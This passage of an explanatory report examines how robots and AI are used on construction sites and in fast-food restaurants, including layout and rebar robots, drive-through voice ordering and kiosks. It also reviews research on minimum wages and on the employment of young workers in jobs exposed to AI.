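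HP's robot looks much better in a case described by BuildOps, a software company. A two-person crew would have needed 348 hours to mark a building's drywall, and one operator with the robot needed 44. The total cost fell by 61 percent, from $52,229 to $20,478, and robot fees made up 84 percent of the lower figure. This result and Virginia Tech's could both be right, because a large floor spreads the set-up over more lines, but the manual figure in the BuildOps case was calculated rather than measured as it was at Virginia Tech.

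Layout robots are well past the pilot stage. Dusty Robotics says its robots have printed layouts on more than 200 million square feet of floor across thousands of projects, according to Construction Owners' *Dusty Robotics Expands Automated Layout Through Hexagon Partnership*. Workers who used to mark layouts with chalk lines now set the control points, check the print and start building sooner.

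### Machines that tie steel

Concrete bridge decks contain a grid of steel bars called rebar. Ironworkers lay the bars, then bend over to tie thousands of crossings with wire so the grid holds its shape when crews pour the concrete. TyBot, from the American company Advanced Construction Robotics, travels above the deck on a gantry. Its cameras find each crossing and an arm ties it.

A TyBot spokeswoman told Pennsylvania's transport department (PennDOT) that the robot ties 98 to 99 percent of rebar crossings. According to PennDOT, a technician follows the machine, and workers mark the missed crossings with paint and tie them by hand. Workers also lay the bars, unless the contractor hires the company's second machine, IronBOT, which carries and places them.

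The two machines and a crew finished a job on a Florida bridge in seven days, half the 14 the crew had expected, according to KHL's *Advanced Construction Robotics heavy lifting robot to ‘provide 50% schedule savings’*. TyBot tied 58,068 crossings in 6.5 shifts, almost 9,000 a shift, and at its usual success rate it would have left several hundred more for the crew to tie. The 50 percent saving is the maker's figure, and it compares the actual time with a forecast that may have been cautious.

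According to Equipment World's *TyBot 3.0* (2024), TyBot had worked on more than 65 US projects by September 2024, when its maker began selling it as well as renting it out. That is real commercial use, though small in a country with hundreds of thousands of bridges. Bridge decks are also unusually convenient for a robot because they are wide, flat and open to the sky, unlike the vertical rebar cages inside columns.

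### Plastering, painting and drywall

After workers hang drywall, finishers cover the joints with a paste called mud, let it dry and sand it smooth, usually several times. A robot from the San Francisco company Canvas sprays the mud and sands it with an arm on a mobile base. Canvas says the robot cuts spraying and sanding from five to seven days to about two, according to Mobility Engineering's *Drywall Finishing Robots Accelerate Construction Schedules* (2025). In December 2025, Okibo launched a machine in the US that sands, paints and finishes drywall at heights of up to 24 feet. People hang the boards, tape the joints, protect the windows and deal with corners that the arm can't reach.

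The best evidence of routine use comes from Singapore. After running ten trials from 2023, its Housing and Development Board, which builds most of the country's homes, decided to use robots for painting and some plastering in half of the new flats it started from 2025. In one two-year trial, a finishing robot raised output per man-hour by up to 30 percent, according to Magzter's *Robots to Paint Walls for Half of BTO Built from 2025 Sites*. That means up to about 23 percent fewer hours for the same amount of wall.

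Makers' claims are far higher. WEIBUILD (2025), a Chinese company, advertises ten times the productivity of manual plastering, based on a pilot in Taiwan where its robot covered three square metres in three minutes. Both figures could be right, because the maker timed the spraying, while the Housing Board's measure covers the whole trade. If spraying takes a quarter of a plastering crew's hours, and mixing, moving equipment, masking and touching up take the rest, a robot that sprays ten times as fast would cut 100 hours of work to 77.5, raising output per hour by 29 percent.

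Hu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of Construction Robots for On-site Lean Construction*, also found economic, social and environmental benefits in a Singapore case study of plastering. One of the four researchers co-founded WEIBUILD and two work for the contractor Kajima, so the study is not independent evidence either.

Another contractor, MCC Singapore, first bought autonomous robots hoping to replace workers. "We paid a very heavy price", a manager named Chua says in *Transforming Construction Sites in Singapore with Automation*, published by JTC, a state agency that develops industrial land. In 2024 the company switched to machines that assist a crew. One lifts heavy concrete wall panels in tight spaces while workers guide it, and a joint study with two government agencies measured a 30 percent gain in output per worker.

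### Bricklayers and earthmovers

Bricklaying seems well suited to robots because every brick is the same. SAM, a machine from Construction Robotics, picks up bricks, applies mortar and sets them on the wall. A mason works beside it and does the corners, the window openings and the inspection, according to Projul, which sells software to builders. The machine therefore suits a straight wall with no openings but not a house with eight windows. *Human-centered assessment of robotics and exoskeletons in construction industry* describes another design that only hands each brick to the mason at a comfortable height. The mason still lays it but no longer bends down hundreds of times a day. Very few sites seem to use either kind, according to BuiltWorlds' figures.

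Earthmoving has more in common with farming. Satellite guidance without AI already helps bulldozer and grader drivers cut the ground to a planned level. On solar farms, the American contractor Mortenson uses one machine to carry up to 100 steel piles and set each in place, and others to drive them in using satellite positioning. The company says in Cadalyst's *Robots Are Coming to a Construction Site Near You* that the pile driving needs about half the usual workforce. A solar farm needs thousands of identical piles on open land, where hardly anyone else is working.

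Start-ups such as Built Robotics fit excavators with sensors and software so that they can dig to a digital plan on their own. Driverless trucks have hauled ore in Australian mines for more than a decade, but mines can keep people off the roads the trucks use. On a city plot, an excavator works among pipelayers, delivery lorries and unmapped cables. Someone has to watch for all of these, and if that person watches only one machine all day, the contractor saves no labour.

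No humanoid robot was working on a building site by August 2026, according to *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026).

### Drones and cameras

Managers used to check progress by walking the site with a drawing and a camera. A drone can now photograph the whole site in minutes, and software joins the pictures into a map to compare with the plan. In a May 2026 survey of members of Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, 36.1 percent flew drones (*ABC Report*, 2026). Of the members with drones, 80.8 percent used them to monitor progress and 77.5 percent for marketing. Most had invested between $1,000 and $10,000, which a fairly small contractor can afford. Not all of this drone use involves AI, since a person may simply look at the photographs. Indoors, some contractors send a four-legged robot with a scanner on its back along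 the same route each week.

Cameras with image models can also detect dangers. Bechtel uses AI as standard procedure to spot missing helmets and other protective gear among its 18,000 craft workers, according to Construction Owners' *Construction AI Adoption Doubles in 2026 as Smart Tools Transform Jobsites* (2026). Skanska, a Swedish builder, uses a similar system to guard sites against intruders.

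Camera systems do some of the watching on a site, but a supervisor still has to talk to the worker without a helmet. Fewer missing helmets would be encouraging but wouldn't show that injuries had fallen. To show that cameras prevent harm, a contractor would have to compare injury rates on similar sites with and without them over a long period, because serious accidents on any one site are rare.

### Why sites resist machines

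Builders have to bring a robot to each building, set it up and take it away again, whereas in a car factory the product moves to the robot. Each building is also different. The Seattle-area contractor GLY, which uses Dusty's robot, advises settling every design question first and starting with a clean, dry, nearly empty floor. An unexpected column, or even a small metal plate in the concrete, can make the robot lose its position.

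Floors are rarely empty because plumbers, electricians and drywall crews overlap their work to finish on time. A pallet of pipes left by one crew blocks another crew's machine, though a worker can step around it. Such obstructions are why the Los Angeles robot printed about 250 feet of line an hour on average, compared with 352 in an earlier controlled study.

Small firms have small budgets and small jobs. Projul estimates that a Dusty robot costs $5,000 to $8,000 a month to lease and pays for itself quickly on projects of more than 50,000 square feet, while an ordinary new American house has about 2,400 square feet.

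Subcontracting is another obstacle, because the firm that pays for a machine may not be the firm that saves labour. On the Los Angeles building, the general contractor's engineers did most of the extra file preparation, but much of the time saved went to the subcontractors' crews. The general contractor gains only if the subcontractors lower their prices, and they have little reason to do so on the first job.

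American states and cities also adopt their own versions of the building codes, and a local inspector has to approve the work. A new method that one inspector accepts may need fresh evidence in the next county. Codes mostly govern the finished building, so they matter little for a robot that prints layout lines but a lot for one that welds a frame or prints a concrete wall.

If software misreads a drawing in the office or a robot drills through a steel cable on site, the owner will claim against the contractor, who may then have to argue with the software company. Many contracts don't yet cover this. Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) reports that the Jones Walker survey found gaps in contract protections, written policies and training, and Loria notes that construction lagged other industries in its rules for human oversight. Not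 using AI may eventually carry legal risk too. Some lawyers argue that a firm could be more liable after an accident if it had ignored a tool that would have predicted it.

Labour shortages give firms a reason to adopt AI and robots despite all these obstacles. In AGC's 2026 survey, 87 percent of firms had openings for craft workers, and 42 percent had projects delayed by shortages of their own or their subcontractors' workers. But firms most often had trouble hiring electricians, and a robot that ties rebar does little to relieve that shortage.

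### Building in factories

Advocates of factory building argue that the work should be brought to the robots. A factory can make wall panels, roof trusses, bathrooms or whole rooms, which a crane then puts together on site. In an automated panel plant, a saw cuts the timber from a digital design, machines hold the pieces square on a flat table, and robots nail them and attach the boards. Each wall can have a different length and its own windows, because the software changes the cuts. The factory avoids most of the problems that make machines hard to use on building sites, because the floor is dry, the light is constant and other trades are not in the way.

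Most new American houses have factory-made roof trusses, and most new detached houses in Sweden use prefabricated timber parts. Factory-built houses, whether modular or panelised, made up only about 3 percent of the single-family houses completed in the United States in 2023, down from about 7 percent in the late 1990s.

Fixed costs are the main difficulty with building in factories. Suppose a panel factory costs $4 million a year in rent, machines and permanent staff. If it makes walls for 400 houses, that comes to $10,000 per house, and if orders halve, it rises to $20,000. A site contractor who loses half the work, by contrast, lays off half the crew. Such swings do happen in construction. In AGC's 2026 survey, 55 percent of firms had at least one project, excluding data centres, cancelled, postponed or scaled back in six months. Katerra, a Californian company that raised more than $2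 billion to build in factories, went bankrupt in 2021, partly because it expanded into many products and projects before its plants ran smoothly.

A factory that makes buildings for several states may have to meet several sets of local codes. Manufactured homes, the American successors to mobile homes, avoid this because a single federal code has covered them since 1976. Their makers shipped about 100,000 in 2024. Workers in those plants still do most of the cutting, nailing and wiring by hand. The plants save money by repeating the same design, buying in bulk and losing no days to rain, so moving work into a factory doesn't by itself mean that robots will do it.

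A crew on site also has to dig the foundations, join the factory-made parts, connect the pipes and cables and seal the roof. Repairs are done on site too, because a plumber replacing a drain in a 1920s house or a roofer called out after a storm works on a building that is already standing, and the damage differs from one building to the next.

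## AI and robots in restaurants

The restaurant machines that have spread furthest take orders and payments at the front. People still do most of the cooking, packing and cleaning, even though a kitchen should suit machines better than a building site does and a chain can copy one design into thousands of outlets. This fits the zero coverage of cooks in chatbot records. Most of the evidence comes from fast-food chains, since independent restaurants rarely publish figures.

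### Kiosks and phone apps

Self-order kiosks usually have no AI in them. McDonald's put them in most of its US restaurants in the late 2010s, and the market researcher RBR counted about 350,000 worldwide in mid-2023, 43 percent more than two years earlier.

Customers can order and pay through a phone app before they arrive. McDonald's *Where Innovation Meets Scale* reports that more than 185 million people in 60 markets had used the company's loyalty programme within 90 days. The company is adding a feature called Ready on Arrival, which uses the phone's location to tell the crew when to start cooking. McDonald's says this can cut the customer's wait by more than half. The crew still does the same cooking, so the feature saves customers' time but very little of the staff's.

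### Why kiosks move staff to the kitchen

Suppose a burger restaurant takes 300 counter orders a day, at a minute each. If 60 percent of customers switch to kiosks, staff spend 180 fewer minutes taking orders. Over a 16-hour day, that frees about 11 minutes an hour for a worker who also pours drinks, hands over trays and answers questions, so the manager can't send that worker home.

Kiosk customers also tend to order more, partly because the screen offers extras every time. If each order takes four minutes to cook and pack, and kiosk orders are 15 percent larger, cooking and packing take another 108 minutes a day. That leaves 72 minutes, which 18 extra customers would use up.

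The published evidence mostly supports this account. CNN reported in 2024 that kiosks had given kitchen staff more work and led customers to order more. *At Your Service on the Table* (Tan and Netessine, 2020) studied a casual-dining chain that put ordering tablets on its tables. Bills rose by about 1 percent and meals became almost 10 percent shorter, so sales per minute of table time rose by about 11 percent. A restaurant that turns its tables faster has to cook more food per hour.

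Aaronson and Phelan (2019) studied the effects of minimum wage increases in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs*. After minimum wages rose, US employment fell in low-paid jobs made up of routine mental work, such as cashiering, but growth in other low-paid jobs offset most of the loss. People who had held the routine jobs also lost pay relative to other workers. The employment changes are consistent with restaurants moving staff from counter to kitchen, but the data cover many industries and can't show whether a particular cashier made that move. Chains rarely publish hours by station, so it is hard to tell whether some restaurants with kiosks would have hired more people without them.

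### How voice ordering works

Drive-through voice ordering depends on AI. A speech model turns the customer's words into text despite engine noise and passengers talking. A second model matches the text to the menu, including changes such as "no onions", and checks what is in stock. The system then shows the order on a screen, reads out the total and sends the order to the kitchen. If the system can't interpret the order, or the customer asks for a person, a worker with a headset takes over.

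The worker who takes drive-through orders usually handles payment or fills drinks at the same time, so voice AI removes interruptions throughout the shift more than it removes a whole job.

The people who help these systems take orders may work outside the restaurant. Presto, a supplier, disclosed in 2023 that remote workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70 percent of orders. A restaurant could therefore report that its own staff did little on an order that a remote worker had typed in.

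### The chains since 2021

McDonald's began testing voice ordering at ten restaurants around Chicago in 2021. Chris Kempczinski, its chief executive, said then that the system got about 85 percent of orders right and that staff had to help with about one in five. McDonald's sold the unit behind the system to IBM that year, and more than 100 restaurants eventually took part in the trial. The company ended the trial in the summer of 2024, after videos of wrong orders spread on social media.

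McDonald's restarted its work on AI drive-thru ordering with Google as its partner. In June 2026 it was testing a system called ArchIQ at five US restaurants, according to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026). ArchIQ's ordering voice, Archy, works in English and Spanish and can respond to a regular who asks for "my usual". PYMNTS reports in *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) that the US rollout starts in 2027 and that every US outlet is already receiving Google computing hardware for it.

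Taco Bell expanded its use of drive-thru AI while McDonald's paused. *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide* (Morris, 2024) described a plan to reach hundreds of outlets by the end of that year. The chain had voice AI in just over 100 restaurants in late 2024 and more than 500 by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *When AI Takes Your Order*. Omilia, the supplier, gives a figure of over 650 for June 2025.

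In 2025, a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water from Taco Bell's voice AI drive-thru system. That summer, the chain's digital chief, Dane Mathews, said a person might do better at busy restaurants with long queues. Taco Bell kept using the system, and by April 2026 it was in more than 890 restaurants, or about one in nine US Taco Bells. Revell (2026) gave the same number in July in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*. The July announcement extended the chain's agreement with Omilia, so it is not evidence of growth since April.

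Wendy's began testing a Google-based voice AI system in Ohio in 2023 and planned to have it in 500 to 600 restaurants by the end of 2025. Dairy Queen and Zaxbys have also deployed voice AI, according to Restaurant Dive. Bojangles, a chicken chain concentrated in the southeastern United States, has gone further relative to its size. QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) reports that the chain's system is in nearly 500 of its roughly 800 restaurants, with another 100 due by mid-2027. The system takes more than 1 million orders a week, or about 2,000 per restaurant, which is consistent with the AI handling most drive-through orders.

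At the burger chain Checkers & Rally's, voice AI takes 1.1 million orders a month, and the share that needs help from the crew has halved since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). Chick-fil-A has chosen not to use voice AI, and its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, says that people will keep taking drive-through orders (WBAP's *Chick-fil-A’s Message On AI* (2026)).

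### Accuracy and speed

The companies' success rates are hard to compare because they measure different things. McDonald's says Archy is 90 percent accurate. A franchise owner in the June test also said 90 percent, but meant the share of orders completed without a person stepping in. Omilia reports more than 90 percent on that measure, but only at its best Taco Bell sites. The Bojangles news release gives a "success rate" of 98 percent.

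The best outside figures come from Intouch Insight (2025), a research company that sends mystery shoppers to drive-throughs. Its study included 120 orders taken by AI at three chains. MediaPost reports that these orders took an average of 3 minutes 53 seconds from the start of the order until the shopper received the food, compared with 4 minutes 15 seconds in the main study. Accuracy was 83 percent for the AI orders and 87 percent in the main study. With 120 orders, the margin of error on the 83 percent is about seven points, so the accuracy gap could be due to chance. The main study also covered other chains, so some of the 22-second gap may reflect differences between chains.

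Customers had to repeat themselves in 34 percent of AI orders, compared with 22 percent across the whole study, according to Restaurant Dive. But the AI's voice came through the speaker more clearly, and it was better at suggesting extra items, which is worth money to the restaurant.

The AI's performance differed widely between chains. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*, which is favourable to Bojangles' AI supplier, Hi Auto, gives these results from Intouch Insight's shoppers.

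| Chain | Staff stepped in | Shoppers who found it "easy and smooth" |
|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 30% | 57% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 23% |

Staff intervened in 22 percent of visits overall. That figure is consistent with 40 visits to each chain, with staff stepping in once at Bojangles, 12 times at Taco Bell and 13 times at Wendy's. With that many visits, the gap between Bojangles and the other two chains is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between Taco Bell and Wendy's could be.

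When employees did step in, accuracy was 90 percent. Intouch Insight's measure of accuracy also depends on the crew, because a worker can leave out the fries even when the system takes the order perfectly. McDonald's 90 percent figure for Archy is therefore not proof that it is more accurate than ordinary drive-throughs, which scored 87 percent.

The average drive-through visit took 5 minutes 24 seconds in 2026, according to Intouch Insight, 11 seconds less than in 2025 and the shortest since 2018. That average covers all orders, whether or not AI took them, so it doesn't show that AI caused the improvement.

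### What happens to the hours saved

McDonald's has made the clearest forecast of saved labour. Ian Borden, its chief financial officer, told investors in September 2026 that Archy could eventually cut at least 50 labour hours a week in a typical restaurant (Durbin, 2026, *McDonald’s bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover*). At $17 an hour, those hours are worth about $44,000 a year. A US McDonald's sells roughly $4 million of food a year. If a quarter of that goes on wages at $17 an hour, the restaurant uses about 1,100 labour hours a week, and cutting 50 would save between 4 and 5 percent.

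Borden said McDonald's doesn't intend to reduce staffing. It wants employees to spend the time saved on ordering with customers or, as with kiosks, on kitchen work such as breading chicken by hand, which it is testing near Chicago. But franchisees run most US outlets and set their own staffing, and the modernisation plan asks them to spend an extra $800,000 per restaurant over time, of which McDonald's will pay part. That expense gives owners a reason to cut some of the 50 hours from their payroll instead.

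Erika Burkhardt, chief legal officer of Taco Bell's owner, Yum! Brands, told a conference in October that voice AI had increased staff retention by removing the "tension points" of ordering, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate*. This is plausible, since listening to one customer while serving another is stressful. But the claim comes from the company, and the restaurants that first received the system may already have been better run than the rest. The same caution applies to Omilia's claim that transactions with voice AI are at least as fast as ordinary ones.

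### Telephone orders

The same technology can answer a restaurant's phone, which requires no drive-through lane or new hardware. Phone answering is therefore one of the few kinds of restaurant AI that a single pizzeria can easily buy. SoundHound, one of the larger suppliers, said in 2024 that its voice system was in more than 10,000 restaurants.

Answering a call takes a host or the nearest cook a few minutes. At busy times, though, calls often go unanswered, and using AI to answer them brings in extra orders instead of saving labour. Fast Casual's *New study reveals revenue gaps from missed calls* (2026) describes an analysis of 12,091 call recordings meant to measure the sales restaurants lose this way. The company behind the analysis, Revmo, sells AI that answers restaurant phones.

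### Fryers, bowls and dishes

Flippy, from the Californian company Miso Robotics, is a robotic arm that works a row of fryers. An image model recognises the food in each basket. The arm then lowers the basket into the oil, lifts it out when the time is up and tips out the food. This saves most of the time a fry cook spends at the fryer, but a person still has to pack the food and clean the machine.

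The burger chain White Castle began testing Miso's frying robot, Flippy, in 2020 and announced in 2022 that it would install the robot in 100 restaurants. In 2025 Flippy was still in a few dozen kitchens at most. Miso advertised an earlier version at about $3,000 a month. That would pay a $15-an-hour cook for 200 hours, or about six and a half hours every day, and only a busy restaurant has that much frying.

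The salad chain Sweetgreen automated more of the work. In its Infinite Kitchen, tubes drop measured portions of ingredients into bowls as they pass along a conveyor. The machine relies much more on dispensers and sensors than on AI. It replaces the workers who fill bowls, but other workers still wash, chop and cook the ingredients and finish each bowl by hand.

Sweetgreen said its salad-making machine cost about half a million dollars and reduced labour costs as a share of sales by about seven percentage points. A restaurant that sells $3 million of salads a year would save $210,000 annually, enough to recover the cost of the machine in about two and a half years. About 30 restaurants had one by the end of 2025. By then, Sweetgreen had agreed to sell the unit that makes the machines to Wonder, a food-delivery company, while keeping the right to use them. Salad is relatively easy to automate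 because the ingredients are cold and loose, and customers don't mind how they are arranged.

In 2024 Chipotle tested two machines for single steps in food preparation, each in one restaurant. One assembles bowls underneath the counter while a worker makes burritos on top. The other cuts, cores and peels avocados before staff mash them by hand.

Kitchens have long washed dishes with machines that contain no AI. Human dishwashers mostly scrape plates, load racks, scrub pans and put everything away. Start-ups are trying camera-guided robotic arms that load and unload the machines, but very few restaurants have one. One early company, Dishcraft, collected dirty plates and washed them at a central site, but it has since closed.

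### Robots that carry food

Serving robots are shelves on wheels that travel from kitchen to table using a stored map, cameras and laser sensors. They need some AI to avoid people. A worker loads the shelves, and the customer often takes the plates off. With the robots, waiters walk less but still do all the talking with customers.

Skylark, a Japanese company, is probably the largest restaurant user of serving robots, with about 3,000 in some 2,100 family restaurants. Skylark says the robots cut the steps its staff walk by 42 percent and table-clearing time by 35 percent. In the United States, the chain Chili's tried a similar robot at 61 restaurants and stopped the rollout in 2022, after staff and customers complained that it was slow and got in the way. Waiters have less to do besides carrying dishes in Japanese family restaurants, where customers order from a tablet and don't tip.

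Small robots deliver meals along pavements. Serve Robotics, one of the main American operators, had built a fleet of about 2,000 by the end of 2025. The robots affect couriers more than restaurant staff, who may now have to carry orders outside. DoorDash, a delivery company, gives new drivers an AI assistant called Dash Buddy. An executive said at the conference where Burkhardt spoke that it can answer about 95 percent of their questions in real time.

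### Forecasts, stock and scales

Fast-food kitchens cook some food before anyone orders it. A forecasting program estimates how many portions of each item customers will buy in the next 15 minutes, using past sales, the weather, the day of the week and current promotions. If it predicts 40 portions of nuggets, a screen prompts the cook to start frying. Simple versions forecast a Friday's sales by averaging those of past Fridays, and newer ones use machine learning. The cook's work hardly changes, but the kitchen throws away less food and the manager spends less time on planning and ordering.

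McDonald's plans to automate stock management and shift scheduling through ArchIQ. In September 2025, Starbucks announced that staff at its more than 11,000 company-run cafés in North America would count stock by pointing a tablet at the shelves, where an image model recognises the products. Starbucks said this let cafés count stock eight times as often. The company wanted more frequent counts, which could use up the labour saved by counting faster.

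McDonald's also weighs orders. A computer adds up what the items should weigh and warns the crew if the bag is too light. This requires a scale and a list of weights, not AI. Already, 10,000 McDonald's restaurants worldwide use the system, and 20,000 are planned to by 2028. A scale easily catches a missing burger, but not a cheeseburger packed in place of a hamburger without pickles.

### Do higher minimum wages speed up automation?

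Restaurant owners often warn that higher minimum wages will make them buy machines. Higher wages do increase the savings from machines. Suppose kiosks cost a restaurant $60,000, last five years and need $6,000 of upkeep a year, or $18,000 a year in all. At a wage of $16 they pay for themselves if they save about 22 hours of work a week, and at $20 if they save about 17. The higher wage changes the decision only for restaurants where kiosks would save between 17 and 22 hours, because those that would save more should already have bought them.

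In *People Versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) found some support for the warning. Using US survey data from 1980 to 2015, they classed a job as automatable if most of its tasks were routine. A $1 rise in the minimum wage lowered the share of low-skilled workers in such jobs by 0.43 percentage points. The effect is fairly small. The study also covers many industries and counts jobs rather than machines, so it can't show that any employer bought machines.

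For *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through*, Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2022) collected the pay of basic crew and the price of a Big Mac from almost every US McDonald's between 2016 and 2020, and recorded which restaurants had touch-screen ordering. Restaurants facing higher minimum wages did not adopt the screens any faster. Instead, they raised prices by almost enough to cover the extra cost.

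This is the best test for kiosks, but it concerns one company that was rolling them out to all its US restaurants at the time. A head office that designs one system for the whole country pays less attention to wages in any one state. Independent restaurants might respond more to local wages, if they could afford the equipment.

Voice AI has also spread in places with low minimum wages. Most Bojangles restaurants are in southern states such as North Carolina, where the minimum is still the federal $7.25 an hour. The going wage there is higher, and a chain short of staff has a reason to automate regardless of the legal minimum.

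The effect could also be slow. Aaronson, French and colleagues (2018), in *Industry Dynamics and the Minimum Wage*, found that after minimum wages rose, more restaurants closed and more opened. They explain this with a model in which an existing restaurant can't easily change its equipment and layout, while a new one can choose a design that needs fewer workers. If they are right, a study that follows existing restaurants for a year or two will miss much of the automation.

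### California's $20 wage

On April 1, 2024, California raised the minimum wage for workers at fast-food chains with at least 60 outlets nationwide to $20 an hour, 25 percent above the state's general minimum of $16.

Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy of the University of California, Berkeley compared fast food restaurants in California with similar ones in states that had not raised their minimum wage. They found a substantial rise in pay and no fall in employment. *Early Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Schneider, Harknett and Bruey, 2024), based on surveys of hourly workers in California and elsewhere before and after the increase, also found large pay rises and no cut in weekly hours. A survey of people who still have jobs would miss some who had lost them.

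Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer (2025) found the opposite in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* They used the near-complete job counts that employers file for unemployment insurance. Between September 2023 and September 2024, fast-food employment in California fell by 2.7 percent relative to the rest of the country, or 3.2 percent after they adjusted for earlier trends. Their middle estimate is a loss of about 18,000 jobs.

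Different starting dates account for some of this disagreement. California's governor signed the law in September 2023, so a comparison that begins then counts the staff cuts owners made in advance, while one that begins in early 2024 includes those cuts in its baseline. The researchers must also assume that Californian fast food would otherwise have grown at the same rate as fast food elsewhere. The state's population and high costs make that uncertain, and a gap of 2 or 3 percent is small enough for the choice of comparison to matter.

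None of the three studies measured restaurants' use of machines. Even if California lost 18,000 jobs, some of the losses would have come from restaurants closing, opening for fewer hours or selling less food at higher prices. The evidence of faster automation is anecdotal. For example, Harsh Ghai, whose family runs about 180 fast-food outlets in the state, told Business Insider in 2024 that he was bringing forward plans to install kiosks. To test whether he was typical, researchers would need a count like the one Ashenfelter and Jurajda made for McDonald's, covering kiosks and voice systems in California and other states before and after April 2024.

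## What has happened to employment and pay

By late 2026, researchers had found no rise in American unemployment that they could trace to AI, but they had found that employers were hiring fewer people in their early twenties for office jobs that AI does well. There is much less evidence about farming, construction and food service, because most of these studies use manual workers as the comparison group to show what happens without AI.

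### How the comparisons work

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, the method Clemens and colleagues used to study the braceros. Researchers take one group that a change should affect and another that it shouldn't, measure how much each group's outcomes shifted, and subtract the second shift from the first.

Suppose unemployment among programmers and clerks rises from 3.0 to 3.6 percent over three years, while unemployment among cooks and cleaners rises from 6.0 to 6.4 percent. The estimated effect of AI is 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a mild recession.

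The result is right only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups' trends were parallel before AI arrived.

### Unemployment and hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30 percent with none. They used the government's monthly household survey, which records the last job of people who are out of work. Unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers during the pandemic because more of them worked in person. Since then, unemployment has moved similarly in both groups, and the average change in the gap since ChatGPT's release is indistinguishable from zero.

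This test can detect a change of about one percentage point in the gap. It would detect a rise in unemployment among exposed workers from 3 to 6 percent, but would probably miss a rise from 3 to 3.5 percent, which would mean roughly 200,000 more people out of work.

Unemployment figures can also miss young people who never get a first job, since they have no previous occupation to report. So Massenkoff and McCrory also counted how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. About 2 percent a month started a job in an unexposed occupation, a rate that held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. There was no such fall for workers over 25. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs,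 found other work or gone back to school.

### Workers aged 22 to 25

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the largest study of young workers. It uses monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from ADP, a company that processes wages for other firms. The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and tracked the number of jobs in each from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

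Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

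Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and don't appear in those where people mainly work through tasks with it. Base pay changed little, though the records don't include bonuses, overtime or tips.

The gap is growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 15 percent in July 2025 by the same calculation. Their first paper gave 13 percent, using a different method that adjusted for events at each firm. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that updates these measures every month.

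The 19 percent figure can count the same person twice. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and five of them become electricians or waiters instead of junior programmers. The exposed group falls to 95 and the other rises to 105. The gap is then 9.5 percent, although only 5 percent of the exposed workers have moved and nobody is out of work. Some such movement has probably happened, but not enough to offset the whole fall, since total employment in the age group fell by 1.9 percent.

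### Objections to the 19 percent

Frank and colleagues (2026) found that AI-exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT. In the ADP records, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, and it kept falling for more than three years after the boom had unwound, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

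A more serious objection is that the fall in employment may reflect education rather than AI. AI-exposed jobs employ far more graduates, and the pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated fall in employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs shrank from 18 percent to 9 percent. In another version of the sample, it shrank from 19 percent to 6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Nobody has yet found a way to separate the two explanations.

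Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute much of the pattern to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat that analysis on the ADP records and found that AI exposure still predicted less hiring of young people.

Interest rates are a weaker explanation. They began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, but the jobs most sensitive to them include construction, which has little exposure to AI. Higher rates should therefore have hurt the comparison group more and narrowed the gap. Adjusting for interest rates leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

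The sample is probably the biggest problem. ADP's clients are larger than average, few of the firms in the study have fewer than ten employees, and restaurants are under-represented. In the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by only about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP records. The 2-point increase could be due to chance. The slowdown in hiring is probably real, but 19 percent is likely too high for the country as a whole.

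### Cooks and builders as the comparison group

Massenkoff and McCrory's unexposed group includes cooks, and the least exposed fifth of occupations in the ADP study includes cement masons and roofers' helpers. Both studies use these workers as a baseline for what would have happened to more exposed workers without AI. If AI changes the baseline workers' jobs too, the comparison misstates its effect.

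These invented cases show what the method would report. Each figure is a change in jobs that AI caused.

| What AI does | Office jobs | Manual jobs | Estimated effect on office jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts office jobs only | -3% | 0% | -3% |
| Cuts every kind of job equally | -3% | -3% | 0% |
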